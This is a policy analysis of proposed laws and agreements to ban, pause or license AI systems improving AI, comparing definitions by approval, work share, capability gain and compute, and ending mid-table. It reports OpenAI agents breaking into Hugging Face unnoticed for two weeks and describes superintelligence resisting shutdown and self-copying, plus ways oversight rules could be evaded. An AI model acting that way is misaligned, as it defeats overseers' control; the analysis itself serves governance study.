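The leaders do not mention self-improvement. Their closest proposal asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The ability to automate AI research could be one of those thresholds, but crossing it would only lead to a meeting of states. The leaders also want AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control. This requirement would count against a closed loop of self-improvement, but OpenAI and Anthropic would both say that they already meet it.

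The most concrete request is for mandatory testing before a model is deployed. Depending on how deployment is defined, this requirement might not cover internal use, which includes most automated research.

### The Future of Life Institute's demands

Brakel responded to the leaders in a statement that called their proposals excellent first steps and asked for a limit on self-improvement, which the leaders had left out. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could help verify a future deal between the United States and China, and warned them not to shield AI companies from liability.

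By November the Future of Life Institute was calling for more than a limit. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president and chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, said that Anthropic should stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and push for a binding law that would make its competitors stop too. Such a law would address the objection that if Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would continue.

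Aguirre said that most experts expect people to lose control if AI systems "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors", but he cited no survey. A larger problem is that he describes AI improving itself without people, while the institute's evidence against Anthropic is mostly about AI assisting staff. The institute notes that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code and that METR found Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. Neither fact means that Claude is building its successor autonomously, since staff still choose the goals and decide what to train. A law based on Aguirre's description could therefore leave most of Anthropic's current work legal. To cover the practices the institute complains about, a law would have to restrict coding agents. The institute has not said which kind of law it wants.

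### Limits on computing power and research

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a full international agreement. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The agreement would indirectly block the use of AI to improve AI by limiting what any developer needs to make a better model.

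Under the MIRI draft, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before starting them. ControlAI's proposal is less strict, requiring a training licence only from 10^25 FLOP. By outside estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as much computing as the MIRI draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at close to the scale of today's frontier models.

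The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers, to be in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster just below that size would have to run at full speed for about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Both limits would become less effective as methods improve, the weakness Miotti saw in computing limits generally. The draft therefore bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban covers methods for training one model across many scattered clusters, which could let a developer avoid the chip limit, and work on more efficient training.

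These research rules apply to people as well as AI systems, so a professor who invented a more efficient training method without using AI would break them. No other proposal discussed so far is this broad.

The drafters acknowledge that the world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that some of the powers involved could help authoritarian governments, although they think the current course is riskier in that respect too. They accept these harms because they think a race to superintelligence is far more dangerous. The case for the draft depends heavily on that judgement. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, the loss of some academic freedom is acceptable, but if the danger is remote, the draft would ban a lot of ordinary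 computer science for little benefit.

Aguirre proposed a looser version in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants to prevent AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, while leaving people free to build powerful tools. He would do this mainly by capping computing power through national law and international agreement. Training would be limited to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and the speed at which a system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do. He would also make developers of the most dangerous kind of system strictly liable, so that they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful.

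The cap on running speed is especially relevant to automated research because it could limit how many AI agents a developer runs at once. It would do so only if regulators counted all the copies working on one project as a single system. A single agent uses a tiny fraction of 10^20 FLOP per second, so a cap applied to each copy separately would hardly matter. Unlike the MIRI draft, the essay does not propose restricting research into better methods, so the caps would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

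### One discovery under each proposal

Suppose a developer asks its agents to find a way to train models with less computing power. The agents run 500 experiments on small models, each using 10^21 FLOP, while staff approve the plan, fix a few problems and read the results. After a month the agents have a method that needs only a third of the usual amount, though nobody has yet used it to train a large model.

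| Proposal | Does it forbid the agents' work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line (IDAIS) | No | Staff approved the work and helped with it |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | No | It contains no specific prohibition, and its example exempts authorised work |
| Türk's appeal, as Brakel reports it | Unclear | It asks for a limit on self-improvement but sets none |
| Leaders' call | No | It does not cover self-improvement |
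| Future of Life Institute, November 2026 | Unclear | It depends on whether help under human direction counts |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Yes | It bans research into more efficient training |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No | The experiments are far below the training cap |

Only the MIRI draft clearly forbids the work, through its ban on research. Its compute caps don't apply, because each experiment is a thousandth the size of the largest run the draft permits, and too small even to report. Compute limits alone may not stop an intelligence explosion, because the agents have just tripled what a developer can do within any such limit. Under Aguirre's cap, the developer could now train a model that would previously have needed 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

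Suppose instead that the agents started the project without approval and nobody noticed for a month. They would still not have improved themselves, and the small models in their experiments would be much less capable than the agents. The developer could therefore argue that the agents had not yet crossed the Beijing line, and would cross it only when they used the method to train a model as good as themselves. On the strict reading, the developer would be at fault much earlier, for building agents that could do this.

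If a human researcher found the same method without AI, the MIRI draft would forbid that too. This is a serious drawback if the danger comes from the speed of AI research and not from better methods as such. But inspectors would not have to find out who had the idea, which could be nearly impossible when a researcher and an agent have worked on a problem together for weeks. ControlAI's rule would forbid the agents' discovery if their help was considerable, but allow the human one. None of the international texts clearly draws that distinction.

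## Bills that would ban or license self-improving AI

In the second half of 2026, legislators in Washington, London and Sacramento began turning such demands into bills. The bill aimed most directly at self-improvement, from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, would ban it until a federal agency can supervise it. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and another in the British Parliament, would ban superintelligence and restrict abilities that could lead to it. None of these bills is law. Other members of Congress have proposed less restrictive bills. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal officials track self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill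 Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna gave the broadcaster CNBC a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act in late September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which relied on CNBC's report, says the bill would ban recursively self-improving models and any that alter their main goals, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". Containment here means the barriers that keep a model inside the environment where its developer runs it.

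Khanna had not yet introduced the bill at that point, as the title of Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) indicates. By early December there was still no public sign that he had introduced it and no public text, so his definition of recursive self-improvement, the most important part of the bill, is unknown.

The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until both federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Khanna would create this agency, which would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Developers would need its licence both to train a model and to deploy one. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. The training licence and the auditors matter for automated research because they would let the agency see and stop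 work on models that a company never releases.

It is less clear whether the ban itself would bind anyone beyond those four companies. Meta is not among them, and a start-up with a new training method and rented chips could also try to build a self-improving system. For developers in China and other rival countries, Khanna wants the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use targeted export controls.

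The criminal penalties in the summary apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Stan mentions no separate penalty for letting a model improve itself. A manager who used an unapproved model to develop its successor could go to prison if "deploy" includes internal use. If it means only release to customers, the company might lose its licence without the manager having committed a crime.

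#### What "on their own" would cover

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already use models to build those models' successors. Whether Khanna's bill would forbid this may depend on the words "on their own", which in Stan's sentence seem to apply only to the second half, about objectives and controls. On that reading, the bill would ban a model from rewriting its shutdown code without permission but allow it to fix a bug in that code at an engineer's request. Recursive self-improvement would be banned even if a company's staff had approved the work.

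If the words apply to both halves, the bill would ban only what models do without people. Almost everything frontier developers now do would stay legal, as it would under the lenient reading of the Beijing red line.

Even without those words, a company could argue that no model has improved *itself*, since an agent's own weights stay the same while it works on its successor. ControlAI's 2025 rule avoids this problem by covering AI systems that improve or develop "other AI systems". Khanna could avoid it by defining recursive self-improvement as a series of models in which each helps build the next. Anthropic's current work would probably meet that definition, with or without human supervision.

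Khanna's choice of advisers suggests he wants the broader rule. He told CNBC he had based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, not on what AI executives asked for. But a court would apply the text, and American courts tend to resolve serious doubt about what a criminal law means in the defendant's favour. Unless the bill explicitly mentions models that work under human direction, developers would have a good chance of being allowed to keep using their agents.

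### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493, so its text is public, unlike that of Khanna's bill.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

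The first test is much easier to meet with the word "matches" than with the usual "far exceeds". Many researchers would use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a system that only equals people across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman is right, the permanent ban could apply to a product that was already on sale.

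The second test does not depend on general intelligence. A system could fail at most office work and still meet the test if it were skilled enough at hacking and planning that it could bring down a government. This makes sense if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, but proving that a system meets the test would be difficult, because nobody can safely check whether it could carry out such a plan.

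#### The pause and the penalties

Companies would have to pause development of less powerful but still advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, they would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

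Individuals who broke or evaded the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company.

The sponsors also argue that the bill would hold companies to their existing promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta and OpenAI saying in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely, and notes that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor its commitment. Their main evidence of the danger is a break-in at Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI agents, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. The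 incident is good evidence that companies can lose track of what agents do internally. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the agents were trying to complete a cybersecurity test, not build a better model.

#### Automated research as a forbidden ability

The bill covers automated AI research in a section on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", though the sponsors' short summary does not mention it. The section lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Others include the abilities to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these characteristics, and the ban on deployment explicitly includes internal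 use.

This part of the bill is much stricter than a ban on AI improving AI. It forbids an ability, so a model that could automate AI research would be illegal even with human approval, and even if its owner used it only to write banking software. The word "possess" extends the rule to anyone who has downloaded such a model, and "fund" could extend it to investors.

Del Schlangen made the main objection to this section in the libertarian magazine Reason in November. He argues that the bill would outlaw systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that today's frontier models already have the forbidden abilities. His best evidence is the sponsors' statement, in the press release unveiling the bill, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another ability the bill forbids. The bill uses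 the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the phrase doesn't narrow the rule.

A defender of the bill could reply that "the process" of AI research means all of it. On that reading, no current model can automate the process, because agents still need help with many research tasks and people choose what to work on. But a model also breaks the rule if it can "greatly accelerate" research, and METR tentatively attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about whether METR's findings meet that standard. But a prosecutor would have a reasonable case, and a company facing dissolution would be unwise to rely on the jury to reject it. Schlangen's reading of the bill is probably correct.

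His complaint that the bill punishes potential harm is weaker, because governments ban owning nuclear weapons without waiting for someone to set one off. The better version of the complaint is that nuclear weapons have hardly any harmless uses, whereas the ability to write and debug complex software is useful to almost every business.

Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Roughly, a person is reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it. A company could therefore break the law unintentionally by building a better coding model that it knew might also be good at AI research.

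#### What supporters have said

Neither sponsor seems to have answered Schlangen directly. At the unveiling, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This would reassure the makers of a specialised tool such as AlphaFold, but it doesn't help a hospital that uses a general-purpose model, because that model may also be able to speed up AI research.

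The provision on removing dangerous abilities is a more promising reply. If the department could let a company keep a model after removing the forbidden ability, the law might not force today's products off the market for good. But AI research consists largely of programming, running experiments and reasoning about the results, and a company would find it hard to remove a model's ability to do those things for AI research while keeping it for everything else.

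Casar now also wants a narrower law. In early November, a day after METR published its findings about Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" should be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support. He wants it to restrict self-improvement until people have better control of the situation. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. A skinny bill that copied the existing bill's list of forbidden abilities would keep the problem that Schlangen describes. Prohibiting specific uses of AI inside frontier companies would avoid that problem, but would require a definition that the current bill lacks.

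Several employees of leading AI companies support the Sanders and Casar bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act but asked for "a more measured approach".

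The bill has little chance of passing, because Republicans control Congress and members have struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States would stay ahead. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it, and could change the definitions.

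### Bills in Britain and California

ControlAI drafted the British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026. It would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Its purpose clause refers to achieving and then maintaining this prevention, so the ban is meant to be permanent. Google DeepMind is based in London, so the law would bind at least one frontier developer directly, though Google could move the work to another country.

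For automated research, the rules on precursors again matter most. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the law would "monitor and restrict the precursors" to superintelligence, which suggests a gentler approach than the automatic ban in the Sanders and Casar bill. British officials could monitor a company's research agents before limiting how it uses them. ControlAI presumably wants automated research to count as a precursor, since it made "No AIs improving AIs" a condition of its 2024 plan.

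Sobel puts less emphasis on that route to superintelligence. In an article for PoliticsHome, he wrote that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He was describing self-improvement by an AI that is already superintelligent. If companies are more likely to reach superintelligence through self-improvement, the powers over precursors would be more useful than the main ban, because officials could use them earlier.

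Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, one that a legislator proposes without the government's backing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that members often propose them to draw attention to an issue. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The bill would also commit Britain to seeking an international agreement. A government could do that without passing a law, so ControlAI may have the best chance of getting this part.

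A state law in California could matter more, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a state senator introduced a package on 7 December 2026 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The package would also strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems in an emergency. Three days earlier, the Office of Sen. Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* announced a proposal to make safety keep pace with rapidly growing AI capabilities, which may be part of the same package. As with Khanna's bill, it is unclear whether "self-improving" covers a model that works for human researchers.

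### How a ban, a moratorium and a licence would affect a developer

A permanent ban, a moratorium and a licensing scheme would each place different requirements on a developer that already uses AI agents for research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic, where agents do about a quarter of the research with little supervision.

Under a permanent ban on the activity, staff would have to do the research themselves again. The company could still sell the agents to other businesses, and it would have a reason to hire more researchers and permanently give up any plan to automate their work. It would probably keep the better training methods the agents had already found, since neither American summary requires companies to discard them. A permanent ban on the *ability* would be far harsher. The company would have to destroy the agents or remove their research skills, because possessing agents with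 those skills would be a crime.

Sanders and Casar describe their bill's restrictions on advanced AI as a temporary pause, which would end once the new department had written its rules. But the bill's list of forbidden abilities would apparently remain, so a developer could submit an excellent safety plan and still be unable to get approval for a model that can automate AI research.

A moratorium would also stop the work on the first day, but the developer would prepare to start again by keeping its agents, collecting ideas to test and perhaps buying more chips. Its wish to restart could be useful if the moratorium ended only when there was evidence that automated research is safe, because the richest companies in the industry would then have a strong reason to pay for the safety research. They would not have that reason if the moratorium ended on a set date, because they could wait.

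The release condition also gives much power to whoever controls it. Under Khanna's bill, a president who disliked the new agency could leave it unstaffed, which would in effect turn the moratorium into a ban. A president who wanted to win a race with China could appoint a director who approved every application in the first week. Trump's speeches suggest the second outcome is more likely under him. Casar's condition, better control of the situation, is even vaguer, and his skinny bill would need to specify who decides when people have achieved it.

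A licensing requirement might not stop the agents at all. Legislators could let existing users continue while the agency considers their applications, and little would change for months. If a developer instead had to wait for approval, the requirement would begin as a moratorium for that company. Khanna's bill combines a ban with licensing in this way, since all developers would be prohibited until they received individual permission.

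What each licence covers also matters. A company-wide licence would let a developer automate one generation of models after another without further approval. If every new model needed its own licence before it could work on the next, the regulator's reviews would limit the pace. A three-month review, for example, would allow at most four generations a year, however fast the developer's agents worked. Khanna's plan to license the training and deployment of models seems closer to licensing each model. It would directly address Miotti's worry that AI systems could produce successors faster than anyone can study them.

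Licensing also handles borderline cases better. An agency could let agents fix bugs in training code but require a person to approve each large training run, and it could change those conditions as the agents improved. Under a criminal ban, companies would have to guess where the limit was until a court decided. But an agency can make mistakes, and it would depend heavily on what developers told it. Licensing will not reassure someone who thinks a single closed loop could produce an uncontrollable system, because one wrongly granted licence could be enough.

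## What counts as an AI improving an AI

Legislators have to define the activity that a ban, moratorium or licence covers, and one reasonable definition can include work that another excludes. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, found a faster way to do an important calculation in Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so the system helped train the models it runs on, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A ban on using AI to improve AI would seem to cover this work. A rule against unsupervised research might not, because people set up the search, and a rule against large gains would not, because the faster calculation shortened Gemini's training by only 1%.

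A law could define AI improving AI by the kind of system that does the improving, how much control people have over each step, AI's share of the research work, the resulting gain in capability, or the computing power involved.

### Seven cases

In the mildest case, an engineer at a frontier developer is writing a training program and accepts the next few lines that a coding model suggests.

*Autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March 2026, is at the other end. A coding agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, then tries another. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, says the agent can run about 100 experiments a night on one chip. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent Karpathy left running for two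 days carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster. The agent was working on a model far smaller and simpler than the one it runs on, but Karpathy expects every frontier developer to do the same with swarms of agents, while people "(optionally) contribute on the edges".

AlphaEvolve also works by trial and error. A programmer gives it instructions, a starting program and code that scores each attempt. Language models then propose changes, and the next round starts from the best-scoring programs, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. AlphaEvolve made the Gemini calculation 23% faster, and a kind of optimisation that used to take experts weeks now takes days. By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips, according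 to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

In two other cases, a model supplies what its successor learns from. It can write training data, for example by working through a million mathematics problems so that the successor can learn from the solutions. It can also score the successor's repeated attempts at a question, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers routinely do both. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 recent papers on self-improvement and found that 340 dealt with models that learn from data or scores they produce themselves.

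A model can also look for safety flaws in another model. It sends the other model thousands of prompts and records which ones lead to harmful answers. The developer then trains the other model to refuse those prompts.

Finally, a customer can use a public model to adapt a small one. A retailer might have a chatbot write sample questions and good answers, then use them to train a small model for its website. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, went further and ran autoresearch overnight on a model that uses company data. He reported 37 experiments and a 19% gain.

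### The kind of system

One possible rule would ban using a found system to improve another found system. "Found system" is ControlAI's term for AI produced by optimisation rather than handwritten code. A court would have to establish whether the tool was a found system and whether its output went into making another one. It could usually establish both from company records.

The rule would forbid most of the seven cases, including model-written training data and the retailer's website model. A developer could legally look for safety flaws but could not fix them by training the second model on the results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to redesign a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. The redesign closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best achievable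 one. A probe gets its weights from training, so it is also a found system, and the rule would forbid this safety work.

The rule distinguishes autoresearch from older tools. Critics told Karpathy that AI companies have used automated search to choose model designs for years. Much of that search relies on random variation or hand-written evolutionary methods, so it would remain legal. Karpathy replied that the old methods are far weaker than a language model that can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. If he is right, it makes sense for the rule to treat them differently.

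Miotti's rule is hard to apply to training code, where he left the edge cases to the courts. Google could argue that AlphaEvolve had improved a program, not a found system, and Karpathy could argue the same about his agent, which edited only a training program. If a court accepted this argument, most automated research would be legal, but if it didn't, the rule would cover every engineer who uses a coding assistant. AlphaEvolve has also proposed a change to a circuit in one of Google's chips, which Miotti's exemption for chip design would allow, so the law could permit one of the tool's results and ban another.

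Agents can also improve without any change to their weights. Chen and colleagues use the word *harness* for everything around a model that turns it into an agent, such as its instructions, tools and memory. An agent can become better at its job by rewriting its own harness, which they call the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. A rule that covered only changes to weights would not apply to this kind of improvement.

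### Human decisions

A second approach would forbid an AI system from choosing an experiment, changing training code or data, or starting a training run unless a named person has approved that step. Ro Khanna's "on their own" wording and the Beijing red line are both of this kind.

Gordon Seidoh Worley (2024) made an early version of the proposal in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, which suggested restricting "closed-loop" AI. In control theory, a closed-loop system responds to the results of its own actions, as a thermostat does, while an open-loop system doesn't, like a heater on a timer. Worley argued that open-loop AI is less dangerous because a person has to step in to improve it and can exercise judgement. He suggested a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs. He guessed, without calculating the figure, that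 this would make people perhaps 20% safer.

Worley listed several problems with his own proposal. Strictly speaking, no system is open-loop, because its outputs affect the world that its later inputs come from. Someone can build a closed loop by joining two open-loop systems. A chatbot with fixed weights looks open-loop but may adjust its behaviour using its memory. A closed-loop AI could be mistaken for an open-loop one until it was beyond control. People will also keep improving open-loop AIs, which could become dangerous anyway.

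Joining systems together is the most practical of these problems for a regulator. A developer could have one agent propose experiments and another judge the results, then say that neither has a loop, so the rule would have to cover the whole process. One commenter objected that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and advanced heating systems work similarly. This is a good reason to drop the general term and keep only Worley's narrower target, AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs.

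Even the narrower rule depends on what counts as a step. The engineer who accepts a suggestion follows the rule, because accepting it is approving it. Karpathy did not approve his agent's 700 experiments one by one, so he would break the rule unless the two days of experiments count as one step. Nobody can approve a million grades one by one. If the law lets a developer approve the grading set-up as a whole, it is hard to explain why Karpathy can't approve his set-up too.

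A scale of autonomy might help define what a ban covers. The team that built the model ZGCM-1 rated its own use of AI from level 1 to level 5. At level 3, AI manages routine work and people approve the decisions that matter. At level 4, it plans, runs and repeats experiments within goals that people set, and at level 5 it also picks the goals. A law could forbid level 4, but the level can vary between tasks in the same project. According to *ZGCM-1* (2026), AI reached level 4 in running experiments and deploying the model, but level 2 in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm. If the highest level in any task counted, the law would forbid this project, although people still did most of the thinking about how the model should learn.

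The most serious weakness is that a person can approve everything without understanding any of it, so a company could meet the rule by paying people to click "approve" all day. Spending five minutes reading about each of Karpathy's experiments would have taken 58 hours, longer than the experiments themselves took. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls approval without comprehension "meaningless" and argues that developers can't meaningfully follow the Beijing red line unless they understand what they approve. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Lawmakers could require the approver to explain the work to an inspector, which would make the rule much stronger but also much slower to follow.

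### AI's share of the work

Instead of counting approvals, legislators could cap AI's share of a developer's AI research and development, for example at 25% in any quarter. A single accepted suggestion would hardly affect that share. People would have to do the rest of the work, which would also limit how much AI could speed up the work overall.

The percentage is hard to work out because it depends on what counts as AI's work. Anthropic would slightly exceed a 25% limit by its August figure of 26%, which covers only the work that AI "leads". The figure rises to more than 90% if it includes all work on which AI at least "collaborates", according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

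The unit of work matters just as much. If a court counted tasks, a developer could change the result by splitting its employees' tasks into smaller ones. If it counted the hours a person would have needed, the grading for a single training run could outweigh the work of a whole team, because a million grades at one minute each would come to about eight years of full-time work. If it counted the hours employees actually spent, AI's share would be close to zero.

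A share limit also doesn't restrict which work AI does. A large company could run a fully closed loop in one department and stay under 25% if enough people worked in other departments, while Karpathy, working alone, might exceed the limit in a weekend. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its automation figures would trigger any restriction. A regulator therefore has no industry number to start from.

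### The gain in capability

A law meant to keep AI from improving too fast could restrict changes based on how much they improve a model. It could ban using an AI system to make any change that raises a model's test scores or training speed by more than 10%. Engineers could still use AI to make smaller improvements.

A 10% threshold would also allow AlphaEvolve's 1% saving, while the retailer would probably break the law, because training a small model on customer questions is meant to make it much better at answering them. Google DeepMind reports that Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The rule would prohibit Klarna's improvement but allow Google's, even though Google's 1% saving probably did more for frontier AI. Legislators could fix this by applying the rule only to frontier models, but 10% would then be very hard to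 reach with a single change.

Small improvements can add up to a large one. The 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found sped up training by an average of about 0.5% each, so the agent would break the rule only if the rule counted them as one change. METR (2026) studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The average record shortened training by only about 4%. A workable rule would therefore have to add up the gains over a year and determine how much of the total came from AI. METR couldn't determine AI's share of the contest's gains, even with a complete public history. Four of the records credit both an AI agent and a person, and METR doesn't know how closely people directed the agents.

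The rule would also apply late, because a developer has to train the successor to find out how much a model's grades or data improved it. By then, the more capable model exists. Developers can estimate the gain from small models, but METR warns that small-scale results may not carry over to frontier models.

A theoretical objection goes deeper. In Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the question is when a loop starts to amplify itself, and the answer depends on the ratio

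R = χa / σ

where *a* is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one over successive generations. Below 1, the effect fades. Suppose *a* is 3, σ is 2 and half of the benefit gets through. R is then 0.75. If the company becomes better at using its agents' results and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2. The loop now amplifies itself, although nobody has built a more capable model.

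A dangerous loop can therefore look slow at first and still involve people. It can also spread across companies. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the combined figure is 1.1, but regulators who examined each company separately would miss it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ in a real company. Still, Burtsev's model gives a clear reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would start just as gains became visible or people stopped making decisions.

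### Computing power

The remaining candidate is a limit on the computing power that AI systems may use for AI development, for example 10^23 FLOP a year per developer. The limit would cover both running the AI agents and the experiments they launch. Under this limit, a court wouldn't need to decide whether an AI had improved.

Autoresearch would fall well below the limit. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a five-minute experiment uses at most 3 × 10^17 FLOP. Seven hundred experiments would use about 2 × 10^20, roughly one five-hundredth of the limit. Writing training data at a frontier developer would exceed the limit. A model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable weights) needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to write one token (a word or part of a word), so a trillion tokens of training data would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the limit. The rule would thus get the two cases backwards,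 forbidding a routine way of producing text while allowing an agent to search for a better way to train AI.

The limit can be partly defended. METR cites research which found that the biggest efficiency gains come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale. If developers can recognise such ideas only in large experiments, the limit would block the most important discoveries. It would also stop a closed loop at a frontier developer, which would need enormous computing power because it would replace thousands of researchers. The limit's main advantage over a rule about human decisions is that it would stop this loop whether or not a manager approved each step, but it would also stop closely supervised work on the same scale.

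In Burtsev's basic model, extra computing power speeds up progress but doesn't change whether the loop amplifies itself. A cap on computing power would then slow the loop without ending it. He adds that computing power can also strengthen the loop, for instance by shortening each generation, so a strict cap might do more than slow it.

### What the rules catch and miss

The table applies the rules as worded above, with their illustrative limits. Its last two rows add two versions of a closed loop at a frontier developer, one with no people involved and one with a manager who approves everything.

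| Case | Kind of system | Human decisions | Share of work (25%) | Gain (10%) | Computing power (10^23 FLOP a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer accepts suggested code | Forbidden if training code counts | Allowed | Adds a little to AI's share | Allowed | Allowed |
| Autoresearch | Forbidden if training code counts | Forbidden, unless one approval covers the run | Depends on Karpathy's other work | Depends on whether 20 changes count as one | Allowed |
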